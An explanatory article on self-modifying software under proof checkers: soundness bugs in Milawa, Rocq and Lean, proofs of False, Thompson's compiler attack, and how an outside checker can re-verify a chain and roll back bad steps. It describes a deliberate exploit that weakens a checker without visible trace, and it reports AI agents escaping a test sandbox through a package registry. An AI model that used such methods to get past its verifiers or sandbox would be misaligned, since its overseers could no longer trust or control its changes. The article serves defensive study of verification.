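# Containing or rolling back an exploited checker flaw in a chain of self-modifications

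## Self-modification under a checker, and what a soundness bug is

Self-modifying software changes its own code. Some designs accept any change, but in others a program called the checker examines each proposed change, together with some evidence for it called the certificate, and accepts or rejects it. A chain of self-modifications is the resulting sequence of versions, each made by changing the version before and each accepted by a checker. A flaw in the checker can let a bad change through, and later versions then build on that change and may inherit a worse checker from it.

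At each step of the chain, the current version proposes a change and supplies a certificate. If the checker rejects the change, the current version continues. If the checker accepts it, the changed version takes over and proposes the next change. In a cautious design, no change can ever modify the checker. In the designs that matter most here, a change may also modify the checker, and the new checker then makes every later decision. Nothing in the chain verifies the starting version or the starting checker, which together form the root of trust. People have to accept them on other grounds, such as reading the code.

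### Acceptance by proof

The most thoroughgoing design of this kind is a theoretical one, the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set out in detail. Its initial software has two parts, a problem solver that deals with the environment and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software itself, whatever its designer knows about the environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. It runs through many small programs, which produce pairs of a candidate rewrite and a proof. The machine executes a rewrite only when the proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem, which has this form for some moment *t* in the near future:

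utility if the machine switches to the rewrite at *t* > utility if it does not switch at *t*

Not switching means keeping the present code and continuing to search, so the right-hand side already accounts for any better rewrite the searcher might find later. This is why Schmidhuber can claim that an accepted rewrite is globally optimal, not just the first small improvement found. The proof is the certificate, and the checker consists of the few instructions that can add a line to a proof, plus a short routine that checks the form of the last theorem.

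A rewrite may replace any of this software, including the proof searcher, the axioms and the target theorem, provided that the old version has proved the replacement better by the old standard. Schmidhuber says the machine might even delete its proof searcher, since in some dull environments the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible. He answers the worry that some later change might be destructive by saying that a target theorem already covers all the later changes that the present one makes possible. This answer relies on an optimality theorem, which assumes that the axioms are consistent.

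Milawa, by contrast, is a program that people have run. It is a theorem prover, a program that finds and checks formal proofs, in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Useful provers tend to be large and complicated, so a common safeguard is to have a small part of the program, the kernel, check every proof. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) puts the kernel of HOL Light, a well-known prover of this type, at about 400 lines of code. If the rest of the program attempts an invalid inference, the kernel rejects it. The proofs are long, however, because a person or program must spell out each one in the kernel's tiny steps.

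Davis (2009), in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, found a way to lower that price: the kernel can replace its own proof checker with a more powerful one. Milawa starts with a Level 1 checker, about 800 of the kernel's 1,700 lines of Lisp, which accepts only the most primitive steps. A command named "switch" installs a new checker. Before the kernel obeys it, the checker then in force must have accepted a proof of the new checker's fidelity claim, which is roughly this:

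whenever the new checker accepts *x* as a proof, there exists a proof *p* with the same conclusion that the Level 1 checker accepts

The claim always refers back to Level 1, although its proof uses the larger steps of the level just below the new one. Nobody has to produce *p*. In *Milawa*, an abstract for a talk on the thesis he had supervised, Moore stresses that the detailed proof only has to exist.

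Ten switches lead from Level 1 to Level 11, which is in effect a full theorem prover. The table shows what each level adds and how the size and checking time of one sample proof change across the levels. Size is given in millions of conses, the ordered pairs from which Lisp builds its data. In the table, a clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold, and a tactic is a proof-finding routine.

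| Level | New kinds of proof step | Size of sample proof | Seconds to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primitive rules of the logic | construction failed at over 25 GB | – |
| 2 | Basic propositional rules | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork, mostly for clauses | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Records of assumptions, updating of clauses | 1,049 | 3,120 |
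| 6 | Core of case-splitting | 426 | 2,737 |
| 7 | Full case-splitting tactic | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | Records of rewriting steps | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | Unconditional rewriting | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | Conditional rewriting | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining tactics | 27 | 163 |

The certificates are still enormous. The proof that admits Level 2 involves 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 GB, and the whole series comes to 13,563 theorems and 8.4 GB. Davis first used the Level 11 prover, without trusting it, to find the proofs, then had it write them out in a form that the lower levels could check. This means the program being checked wrote the evidence in its own favour, which is harmless as long as the checker at the bottom is correct, because a sound checker rejects a bad proof regardless of what wrote it.

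So a great deal depends on Level 1. Davis kept it simple enough for people to read and gave an informal proof that its logic is sound. He thought a prover's proof of its own fidelity was unconvincing, and compared it to asking someone whether they ever lie. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) gives the technical reason: a prover with a bug may be able to use the bug to prove that it has none. Anyone who uses prover A to show that prover B is correct still has to trust A, even if A and B are the same program.

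Davis and Myreen later supplied the missing evidence using HOL4, a different prover. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's source code implements that logic faithfully, and that Jitawa, a Lisp they built for the purpose, executes the kernel correctly down to the machine code. Together these proofs show that Milawa on Jitawa can never report a false formula as a theorem, however anyone uses the switch command. They found no soundness bug in the kernel, but they did find two small errors, a missing entry in a table of functions and a failure to reject definitions with malformed parameter lists. Both errors were in the main text of Davis's dissertation, where many careful readers had missed them. Milawa still has a root of trust, which now includes HOL4, a mathematical model of the processor, a small unverified program that starts Jitawa, and the physical computer.

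### Acceptance by test

Most software changes are accepted after somebody tries them, which takes less work than proving that they are improvements. Schmidhuber describes an earlier system of his, the success-story algorithm, that tested changes to itself. The learner's policy could modify the way it modified itself, and from time to time the algorithm undid modifications that had not measurably increased the rate of reward. The measurement ran up to the time of the review, so a modification was also judged by the later ones it had led to. Rollback was part of the design, but the learner's own modifiable policy determined when these reviews took place. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 coding agent that rewrites its own code, also tests its changes, using benchmark scores where the original Gödel machine requires a proof.

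The certificate in such a chain is a record of test results and covers only the cases tested, so a bad change can pass even when the testing program has no fault. If a proof checker accepts a false theorem, however, then the checker, the axioms or the machine it runs on is broken.

### Soundness bugs and the proof of False

A proof checker can err by rejecting a valid proof or by accepting an invalid one. Rejecting a valid proof makes extra work for someone but does no other damage. Davis and Myreen remark that a new checker that accepted no proofs would be perfectly safe to install, though useless. A flaw that lets the checker accept an invalid proof is a soundness bug. By their definition, such bugs let provers "claim to have proven formulas that are not theorems".

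People who find a soundness bug usually demonstrate it with a proof of False. In the proof assistant Lean, False is a built-in statement that by definition has no proof. Milawa's nearest equivalent is the formula "true equals false". A system that contains a proof of either can prove every other statement too, so striking that one absurd result from the list may not be enough. The rules this requires are elementary, and Moore's slides *A “Self-Verifying” Theorem Prover* (2009) list the ones in Milawa. Suppose that the checker has accepted both a formula A and its negation, not-A, and let B be any formula.

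1. The rule of Expansion allows one to add any alternative to a proven formula. From A it gives "B or A", which is the same as "A or B".
2. The same rule applied to not-A gives "not-A or B".
3. The rule of Cut takes "A or B" and "not-A or B" and removes A, which leaves "B or B".
4. The rule of Contraction turns "B or B" into B.

The argument doesn't depend on what B is, so it works for every formula. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. Milawa can prove that true and false differ, so an accepted proof that they are equal immediately gives the contradictory pair. Any other false theorem does the same if Milawa can refute it.

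Only the starting pair was bad. The four steps are legitimate, and a checker without any bug would approve them. Milawa's kernel also keeps a list of the theorems it has accepted, and a later proof may cite any of them in one step. A false entry on that list stays usable even after someone repairs the flaw that let it in.

For a chain of self-modifications, the important choice of B is a statement about the next version. In Milawa, the fidelity claim is an ordinary formula, so given a contradiction, one can prove it even for a checker that accepts everything. The kernel's other conditions concern only form, such as requiring the new checker to be a defined function with four arguments. Davis and Myreen's theorem rules this out for Milawa on Jitawa, to the extent that their assumptions hold. In a Gödel machine, B can be the target theorem for any rewrite, and Schmidhuber's guarantee no longer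 applies because it assumes consistent axioms. In either system, the result can be a weakened checker, one that accepts more than it should because an earlier accepted modification changed it. Bad changes can then pass without the original bug or a contradiction.

### Flaws that exist and flaws that have let something through

A checker can have a soundness bug without having accepted anything through it. *Metamath Zero* (2019) recounts how John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, modelled its kernel in 2006 and used HOL Light to prove it sound. He left out the underlying programming language, OCaml, and openly said that one could violate soundness through its mutable strings, which a program can alter after creating them. This publicly known flaw did not imply that any theorem in a HOL Light library was false. A flaw counts as exploited only once the checker has accepted something through it,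 as happened with a bug in Lean's kernel in July 2026.

An exploit can be accidental or deliberate. In an accidental one, a person working in good faith or an automated tactic builds a proof in which one step happens to rely on the flaw. In a deliberate one, someone writes a certificate to exploit it. An accident probably leaves one false lemma, visible under its own name, and the damage extends only to work that uses it. A deliberate attacker can do more damage by using the contradiction once to install a weaker checker and submitting nothing afterwards that looks odd.

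Automated search fits neither description well. The Gödel machine's searcher favors short, quick proof-producing programs and acts on the first target theorem it reaches. If an implementation had a bug that let a short bogus proof through, the searcher might well find that proof before a long valid one, without anyone intending it. Such a search could easily hit a bug that mathematicians would be unlikely to meet in years of ordinary work.

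Often there is no human review to fall back on. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration that settled 22,028,942 questions about which algebraic laws imply which others. Earlier projects of this kind relied on human moderators to review contributions, but this one was too large for that, so participants had to write their results in Lean, which checked them. Only 10,657 of the roughly 8.2 million true implications needed a direct proof. The rest followed from general properties of implication, for instance by chaining implications together.

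If a checker accepts a bad step, the running system has only its current checker to consult, and the bad step may have changed that checker. A person who has only a copy of the latest version is hardly better off. The original Milawa could save its current state as a new executable, and whoever received that file got the Level 11 prover without the proofs that had justified it. Someone who kept the Level 1 kernel and the certificates can run the whole series again. For Milawa, this means checking a 4 GB file, which takes five days on Jitawa. The result can be trusted only if the flaw was not in Level 1, or if someone has found it there and repaired it.

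## Does one bad acceptance corrupt everything after it?

There is a simple argument that one exploited flaw ruins a chain of self-modifications for good:

1. Each version gets its justification from the version before, whose checker accepted it.
2. A bad step can change the checker.
3. Every later judgement comes from the changed checker, including the judgement that the checker is in order.
4. So nobody can trust anything that the chain accepts after the bad step.

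The argument that one bad acceptance corrupts everything after it holds for judgements made inside the chain, but it fails if a sound checker survives outside the chain, along with the old certificates and unaltered records of the versions.

### Judgements made inside the chain

Suppose a bad certificate has installed a checker that accepts everything. If someone asks the running system to prove that its checker is faithful, the system can offer any text as a proof, and the checker will accept it. A system with a faithful checker might also pass, so passing doesn't distinguish them. A later step could even happen to restore a sound checker, and people who relied on the chain's own verdicts couldn't tell that it had.

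Testing the checker on certificates known to be faulty is more useful. If it accepts one, the tester has found a flaw, but if it rejects them all, the tester has learned only about those certificates. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, trace this imbalance to the logical form of the claims. One example proves that a program can go wrong, and anyone can confirm the example by running it. The claim that a program never goes wrong covers every possible input, which no list of passed tests does. Kang and Kim also prove, under mild assumptions, that choosing attacks more cleverly does not remove this limit. If a testing program proposes attacks on other programs, tries them, and reports "no violation found" after a computable number of failures, it will give that report about infinitely many unsafe programs.

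A step in the chain that can change the checker can often change the tests too. A proof of soundness doesn't solve this problem, because a flawed checker may accept a bad proof that it has no flaw, as the designers of Milawa knew. Kang and Kim say that safety proofs in general depend on a sound verifier and cannot establish that the verifier is sound.

### What an outside checker can establish

The premise about justification confuses whether the checker in one version accepted the next with whether that change was justified. Justification depends on the certificate, a finite object that anyone can examine again. Kang and Kim stress that checking a candidate proof is a computation of limited length, and that its result doesn't depend on how anybody obtained the candidate. So a certificate may be valid even if the weakened checker's approval of it is worthless.

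To see exactly what a re-check gives, let S₀ be the starting version and S₁ to Sₙ the later ones. Let φ be the specification, meaning the property that every version is supposed to have. The certificate pᵢ belongs to the step from Sᵢ₋₁ to Sᵢ and should prove this claim:

Cᵢ: if Sᵢ₋₁ meets φ, then Sᵢ meets φ

Let V be an outside checker that is sound, so that whenever V accepts a proof of a claim, the claim is true. Then the following holds for every k up to n:

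**If S₀ meets φ and V accepts p₁ to pₖ, then Sₖ meets φ.**

The proof is by induction on k. For k = 0 there are no certificates to check, and S₀ meets φ by assumption. For k > 0, suppose the result holds for k − 1. V has accepted p₁ to pₖ₋₁, so Sₖ₋₁ meets φ. V has also accepted pₖ and is sound, so Cₖ is true. These two facts imply that Sₖ meets φ.

This proof doesn't rely on the checkers inside the chain, so its conclusion would hold even if one of them had been accepting everything since the second step. Programmers who verify ordinary software use the same kind of induction. As Kang and Kim describe it, they find a property that is true at the start, stays true after every step of the program, and rules out a violation. Their proof covers all the steps of a fixed program at once. But nobody knows the steps of a self-modifying chain in advance, so each step needs its own certificate, and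 the result holds only up to the last certificate that V has accepted.

V must also be able to read the certificates. In Milawa, each level's certificate uses the proof steps of the level below, so anyone re-checking the series has to check the levels in order. If the certificate for Level 5 fails, the Level 5 checker, which is needed to read the Level 6 certificate, remains unverified. Someone would then have to rewrite the Level 6 certificate in the smaller steps of Level 4, which could make it much larger.

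"Sound" means that V accepts only genuine proofs in its theory and that the theory proves nothing false. Kang and Kim point out that if φ says some bad event never happens, a proof of φ can be relied on as long as the theory is consistent. If φ were false, some particular run would lead to the bad event, and the theory could prove this by working through the run step by step, so it would prove both φ and its negation. The same reasoning works for a chain if the theory also proves that S₀ meets φ, because it can then combine the conditionals and prove φ for Sₖ outright. If people trust S₀ only because they have read its code, consistency isn't quite enough, since a consistent theory can still prove a false conditional.

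The records must also be unaltered, because V's verdict covers only the versions named in the certificates, and somebody has to make sure that those are the versions that ran. Kang and Kim illustrate the problem with an incident of July 2026, when agents built on an OpenAI research model left an isolated test environment through its package registry. People had tested the environment on the assumption that the registry only fetched packages, but it could also be made to send requests from the server. A safety proof based on that assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have got out.

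V itself needs a justification, and the regress has no end. Kang and Kim note that a theory strong enough for such proofs cannot prove its own consistency, and that a stronger theory which could prove it raises the same question. But this problem applies to every checked proof, whereas the specific fear about the chain was that a bad step had altered the checker. V has not been through the chain, so no step could have altered it. The remaining danger is that V has the same bug as the original checker and accepts the same bad certificate, which is a reason to use a repaired or separately written checker.

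### A rejected certificate does not show that the change was harmful

If V rejects pᵢ, then pᵢ does not prove Cᵢ. The step is unjustified, but Sᵢ may still meet φ, and another certificate might show that it does. If the exploit was accidental, the claim may well be true.

A failed proof shows only that this particular proof doesn't work. Kang and Kim observe that a run of failed attempts looks the same whether no proof exists or the search hasn't reached one yet. They add that some safe programs have no safety proof at all in a given theory. Showing that Sᵢ is harmful requires an actual violation, such as an input on which it does what φ forbids. Anyone who treats every rejected certificate as an attack will therefore overestimate the damage. It would be just as wrong to leave the steps with rejected certificates in place because nothing has gone wrong so far, since that shows only that they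 have passed the tests they have faced.

### Logical, evidential and causal dependence

"Everything after the bad step depends on it" can mean three different things, and each calls for a different repair.

A later step depends logically on a bad one if its certificate uses something the bad step supplied, such as a false lemma. Rechecking that certificate will not reveal the error if the checker takes the lemma as given. Someone has to find every certificate that cites the lemma, then either prove those steps without it or remove them.

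Evidential dependence is much wider, covering everything the weakened checker accepted, whether or not the certificate needed the weakness. The only problem with such a step may be that the weakened checker approved it, in which case a sound checker can clear it by accepting the same certificate. This dependence makes the argument for permanent corruption look strong, but it is also the easiest kind to remove.

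Causal dependence arises because the bad version could do more than judge certificates. While it ran, it may have deleted files, sent messages, altered the log, or influenced which changes the system proposed next. Re-checking certificates can't restore a deleted file. A sound checker rejects a bad proof whatever wrote it, so the influence on proposals matters mainly where φ leaves a choice open. Out of many changes that all satisfy the specification, a corrupted version could keep proposing the ones that serve some purpose the specification doesn't mention, and every certificate would pass.

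### A ten-step chain

In the following invented chain, the three kinds of dependence do not coincide. The system is a program that stores records. Its specification requires that the program never lose a record and that its checker accept only proofs that are valid under the original rules. One of those rules requires every new function to come with a proof that it terminates, meaning that it always finishes and returns a result.

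Step 4 drops this rule. The certificate for this step is supposed to prove that the rule is redundant, and the checker accepts it because of a bug. After someone discovers the bug, an auditor rechecks all ten certificates with a repaired copy of the original checker.

| Step | Change | Result of the re-check | Truncation | Selective undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faster sorting | Passes | Keep | Keep |
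| 2 | New index | Passes | Keep | Keep |
| 3 | Quicker test for duplicates | Passes | Keep | Keep |
| 4 | Termination rule dropped | Fails | Remove | Remove |
| 5 | Lossless compression of records | Passes once restated without step 4 | Remove | Keep |
| 6 | New search function | Fails: no termination proof | Remove | Remove |
| 7 | Better memory management | Passes once restated without step 4 | Remove | Keep |
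| 8 | Tool for linking related records | Uses the function from step 6 | Remove | Remove |
| 9 | Automatic deletion of old records | Fails: relies on a contradiction | Remove | Remove |
| 10 | Faster compression | Passes once restated without step 4 | Remove | Keep |

Truncation discards the first bad step and everything after it, which leaves three steps. Selective undo removes the bad steps and whatever depends on them, which leaves six.

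p₅ has to be restated because the original proves only that if S₄ meets φ, then S₅ does. S₄ does not meet φ, because its checker lacks a rule, so that conditional is true whether or not S₅ meets φ. The repaired checker may well accept p₅ as it stands, but the auditor would learn nothing about compression from that. The auditor needs a certificate for a new version, S₅′, which is made by applying the compression change directly to S₃. Applying step 7 to S₅′ then gives S₇′, and applying step 10 to S₇′ gives S₁₀′. The induction covers the new chain S₀, S₁, S₂, S₃, S₅′, S₇′ and S₁₀′. None of the three primed versions has run before, so it would be sensible to test them before relying on them.

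Steps 6 and 9 both have rejected certificates, but the two cases are very different. The search function in step 6 always finishes. Its certificate lacks a proof of this only because the weakened checker no longer required one. If somebody writes the missing proof, step 6 can return, and step 8 with it, provided both pass when restated. The chain then keeps eight steps.

Step 9 cannot be reinstated, even with a better certificate, because the change itself violates φ. Its certificate defines a function by the equation f(n) = f(n) + 1. No program can compute such a function, and the termination rule is meant to reject definitions like this. Subtracting f(n) from both sides gives 0 = 1, and from that contradiction the certificate derives the false claim that deleting old records loses no records.

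Steps 5 to 10 all depend evidentially on step 4, because the weakened checker accepted them, but three of the six pass the re-check. Step 8 also depends logically on step 6. The table doesn't show the causal damage. S₉ and S₁₀ ran with the deletion routine, and S₁₀′ will not contain the records they deleted unless someone has a backup.

How much selective undo saves depends on how the steps are connected. If steps 7 to 10 had all used the search function from step 6, the auditor would have saved only steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 until somebody supplied the missing proof.

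### Rocq's universe check

The ten-step chain contains a bad step that can be found, and its certificate fails. A flaw in the Rocq prover, a widely used proof assistant formerly called Coq, fits this pattern less easily, because the user is allowed to take the step that weakens the checker.

Every expression in Rocq has a type, and types themselves have types. Rocq sorts types into levels called universes to keep a type from containing itself. The kernel records the required order of the universes in a universe graph, and it should reject any term that would make this order inconsistent. Without this check, Hurkens' paradox leads to a proof of False. Users can switch the check off for part of their work, for instance inside a module (a named block of definitions).

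Rocq keeps its universe-checking setting in two places, according to VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close*, an advisory on CVE-2026-72714. Closing the module restores the global flag but leaves the universe graph's own copy switched off. According to the documentation in OCaml's *package rocq-runtime*, when that copy is off in version 9.2.0, a comparison of two universes always returns true, and the functions that add constraints may ignore inconsistent ones.

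From then on, the kernel accepts terms it should reject, even though the command Test Universe Checking reports that the check is on. After the module has closed, a user can prove False without any axiom, plugin or unsafe feature. Print Assumptions, which lists the assumptions a theorem rests on, then shows none.

This is close to what the argument for permanent corruption describes. The checker has been weakened, it makes all the later judgements, and both built-in commands for detecting a problem report none. No one had to tamper with those commands. Test Universe Checking evidently reads the flag that Rocq did restore. An auditor looking for a suspicious step would find only a module that switched off a check, as Rocq permits, and appeared to switch it back on. The safe course is to re-check everything accepted after the module closed. The induction still works because it doesn't depend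 on the state of the chain's own checker.

The natural outside checker here is coqchk, a separate program that re-checks Rocq's compiled files. VulnCheck does not give a coqchk result for this flaw, but there is good indirect evidence that coqchk would catch it. In the coqchk 8.20 source code (Debian's *mod_checking.ml*), the function that re-checks each constant, Rocq's term for a named definition or theorem, uses the settings stored with that constant. If the stored setting for the universe check were off, coqchk would skip the check too. But Print Assumptions is meant to report constants with unsafe settings, and it reports none here, which suggests that the setting is on. In that case coqchk should apply the check and reject the proof.

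Two related flaws behaved this way. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes a case in which Rocq copies a definition from one module into another and loses the record that universe checking was off when the user wrote it. Print Assumptions passes the resulting proof of False, but coqchk rejects the compiled file. The project's list of serious bugs, in Debian's *critical-bugs.md* for version 8.20, includes this flaw and another in which Print Assumptions misses a disabled universe check. It rates the risk of both as "moderate" for people who don't use coqchk and "none" for those who do.

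On balance, coqchk probably rejects a proof of False made with CVE-2026-72714, but this is an inference from its design and from similar cases. Re-checking a module that legitimately switched the check off might trigger the same clean-up mistake inside coqchk. Coqchk and the kernel can also share faults. The same Debian list includes a bug in the handling of built-in operations that affected both programs from version 8.11 to 8.18. However, according to that list, running coqchk on a large mathematical library exposed an earlier universe bug, in which Rocq failed to save some of the constraints in its compiled files.

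It is also uncertain which release fixes the flaw. VulnCheck lists every version up to 9.2.0 as affected and lists no fix. The Linux distribution Fedora closed its record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (Vasilev, 2026), on 6 October 2026 and gave packages of Rocq 9.3.0 as the fixed version. This may mean only that Fedora moved to a newer release. The update that closed the record contained 209 packages, most of them presumably unrelated to the flaw, and Red Hat (2026), which runs the tracker, shows the same update on its record of another Rocq flaw. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026), a page that collects data on vulnerabilities, still gave no fixed version on 21 November.

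So 9.3.0 is the version most likely to contain the repair, though there is no clear confirmation that it does. OffSeq lists public code that demonstrates the flaw, so anyone who needs to know can compile that code with 9.3.0 and check the compiled file with coqchk.

OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, lists the change that introduced the bug as unknown and treats all earlier versions as affected, so anyone re-checking old proofs has no safe date to start from. In practice, fewer proofs are at risk, because the flaw matters only where someone switched off the universe check inside a module and then kept working in the same session.

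### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a harder case in 1984 in his lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into a binary, which the machine runs. Compilers are often written in the language they translate, so people use the existing compiler binary to build the next one. That makes a chain of versions. Thompson showed how to corrupt it without leaving any trace in the source:

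1. The attacker adds two pieces of code to the compiler's source. The first recognises the login program and inserts a back door, so that login also accepts a password known to the attacker. The second recognises the source of the compiler itself and inserts both pieces again.
2. The attacker builds this source with the honest compiler and installs the result as the official compiler.
3. The attacker deletes both pieces from the source.
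4. The next person to build the compiler starts from clean source but uses the corrupt binary, which puts both pieces back.

Rebuilding a compiler from clean source doesn't help if the compiler doing the rebuild is corrupt. The corrupt compiler reproduces itself from that source, just as an uncorrupted compiler built from the same source does. A test that rebuilds the compiler and compares the result with the one in use will therefore pass in both cases.

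An audit of the source would also pass. Suppose every change to A came with a flawless certificate and V accepted them all. The induction would correctly show that the latest source meets its specification, but the machine is running t, which no certificate covers. This violates the requirement that the recorded versions be the ones that actually ran. In the terms used above, the damage is entirely causal: a bad program ran and produced the next one, without any proof citing a bad lemma or any weakened checker approving anything. Rolling the source back, even to a version from before the attack, makes no difference as long as t does the compiling.

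The corruption can therefore last indefinitely inside the chain, but only while t can recognise the compiler's source, and a thorough enough rewrite might escape it. A more dependable remedy has to come from outside. Either an old binary from before the attack or an unrelated compiler can translate A without using t. A detection method called diverse double-compiling is also based on using an unrelated compiler.

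The outside compiler must be independent, though. A compiler once built with t might carry the same corruption if t's recognition code covered it, and Thompson warned that an attacker could plant the same kind of bug lower down, in an assembler, a loader or the hardware's microcode. If no independent compiler exists, somebody has to write one without using a suspect compiler, perhaps a very simple one in machine code, before the clean source is of any use.

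## An exploited flaw in practice: the Lean kernel in July 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The proof relied on a soundness bug in Lean's kernel. The kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separately written checker. This is probably the best documented case of a major proof assistant's kernel accepting a false theorem.

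### From a disproof to a proof of False

*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic, describes the procedure behind the conjecture. If a number is even, it is halved; if it is odd, it is multiplied by three and one is added. The same rule is then applied to the result, and so on. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually leads to 1, so a disproof has to show that some number never does.

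Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, wrote a postmortem of the incident, which the forum user skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to de Moura, Kumar produced the proof with the help of AI. The proof passed the two checks a sceptical reader would make first. It contained no "sorry", the placeholder that lets Lean users leave part of a proof unfinished. Brossard (2026) points out in the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that Lean also reported that the proof used no axioms.

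On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it as issue 14576. This confirmed that the kernel was flawed, because a proof of False can't be right, while a disproof of the Collatz conjecture conceivably could be. The developers had a fix ready an hour later. Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day. The release notes (Lean, 2026) credit Kumar with discovering the bug and Gopinathan with reporting it.

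Tracing the false theorem to the bug took three days. The conjecture's fame probably helped, since mathematicians would look hard at any claim to have settled it. An exploit in a chain of self-modifications would attract less attention, because everyone expects each certificate to prove that the next version is safe.

### The parameter that the kernel never checked

Lean treats a proof as an expression and the statement it proves as that expression's type. The kernel checks a proof by checking types. If the kernel accepts an expression with the wrong type, someone may be able to use it to prove a false statement.

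Lean users define many of their types inductively, by listing the constructors, which are the permitted ways of building a value. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by another list. The type of the items is a parameter, so there are lists of numbers and lists of words. A definition is nested when the new type appears inside another inductive type, as in a tree where each node holds a list of smaller trees.

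Lean's kernel converts nested definitions into a simpler form before it checks them. A comment in its source code, which a user quotes in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive, describes the conversion. For the tree, it works like this:

1. The user declares that a tree is a node with a list of trees.
2. The kernel copies the definition of a list and fills in "tree" as the type of the items. The result is an auxiliary type, "tree-list", which is either empty or a tree followed by another tree-list.
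3. In the definition of a tree, the kernel replaces "list of trees" with "tree-list".
4. The kernel checks the two definitions together.

The conversion loses nothing in this example, because "tree" still appears in the auxiliary type. But suppose lists had another parameter, a numerical label, which none of their constructors used. Lean's developers call this a phantom parameter. Somebody could then define a tree as a node with a list of trees labelled 7. The auxiliary type is made from the constructors of a list, which don't use the label, so the 7 disappears in the second step. The kernel checked only what remained, so anyone who replaced the 7 with a meaningless expression could get the whole definition accepted, with that expression still in it.

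The meaningless expression in the exploit was a malformed projection. A projection takes one field out of a structure, which is a record with a fixed set of fields. The exploit applied a projection meant for one structure to a value of an unrelated structure. Brossard explains that the kernel then has a type for the expression that doesn't match what the expression means, and an attacker can use this mismatch to build a proof of False.

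To save work, the kernel uses hashes, short numbers computed from expressions, to recognise repeated expressions. The published demonstration also pads two different expressions until their hashes match. Brossard's account of the root cause includes this collision, but NVD's *CVE-2026-72844 Detail*, the entry in the US government's database of software flaws, treats it as a technique for reaching the flaw.

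Sources also disagree about the projection. Brossard attributes the flaw to the kernel's failure to check that a projection matches its structure. The Lean Kernel Arena, which runs many Lean checkers on the same test files, has a test based on this exploit. Its description, *Test "nested-unused-param"*, calls the projection "merely the payload" and attributes the flaw to the unchecked parameter. The repair supports the Arena's account, because it makes the kernel check the types of phantom parameters. Anyone who searches old proofs only for mismatched projections could therefore miss an exploit that hid some other bad expression in an unchecked parameter.

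#### Why it took a metaprogram

Nobody could have exploited the flaw by writing ordinary Lean definitions. Lean's frontend, which translates what users type into the expressions that the kernel reads, checks all the parameters and would have rejected the bad one. But Lean also lets people write metaprograms, which build proofs and definitions while Lean is processing a file and can send a definition directly to the kernel. Many metaprograms are legitimate, and a project may import one as part of another package, which is why Brossard compares the flaw to an attack on a software supply chain.

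The exploit used the normal route into the kernel, with nothing switched off and kernel checking at its strictest setting. The Rocq flaw, by contrast, required the user to disable the universe check first.

It also differs from a bug the developers had fixed less than a week before. Patrick Hulin found that one with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean (2026) describes it in the notes for version 4.32.1, released on 22 July. To exploit it, a malicious metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already have used cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that might be dishonest. Kumar's exploit worked against comparator too, because the bad definition itself exploited the kernel, even after being exported and loaded elsewhere.

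The choice of kernel for re-checking therefore matters. Brossard used the flaw to prove 0 = 1 in Lean 4.31.0 and then ran Lean's replay tool, leanchecker, on the proof. The tool accepted the proof because it used the same faulty kernel.

De Moura calls the flaw an implementation bug and says there is no hole in Lean's underlying theory, but a consistent theory does not protect against code that omits a check. The written theory may also not cover everything the kernel does. The Zulip user who quoted the source comment had first consulted *The Type Theory of Lean* and found that it did not cover even mutual definitions, in which several types refer to one another. The user suspected this was because it described Lean 3, an older version.

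### How the same proof passed nanoda

Nanoda does not have the kernel's bug, as Lean says, but it did accept the forged proof, as Brossard says, because of a different bug. Lean's release notes and the security advisory are therefore both right about nanoda, though they seem to contradict each other.

Chris Bailey wrote nanoda, an independent implementation of Lean's kernel, in Rust. Unlike the official kernel, it checked the parameter that disappears from the auxiliary type. However, older versions did not verify the structure name in a projection, so they accepted the malformed projection. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and nanoda had a fix a week before Gopinathan reported the bug in Lean. Kumar's proof had passed a copy of nanoda that was about a week old.

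| Checker | Examines the phantom parameter | Detects the mismatched projection | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean kernel before the fix | No | Never examines it | Accepts |
| nanoda before its own fix | Yes | No | Accepts |
| Lean kernel after the fix | Yes | Yes | Rejects |
| nanoda after its own fix | Yes | Yes | Rejects |

The timing implies that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof on the day Kumar published it, three days before anyone identified the bug in Lean. De Moura concludes from this that checking with an independent kernel still works, as long as people use current versions of both programs. Brossard concludes instead that independent re-checking was not enough against this flaw. He is right about the old nanoda, but in his advisory he leaves out the unrelated bug that explains why it failed to reject the proof.

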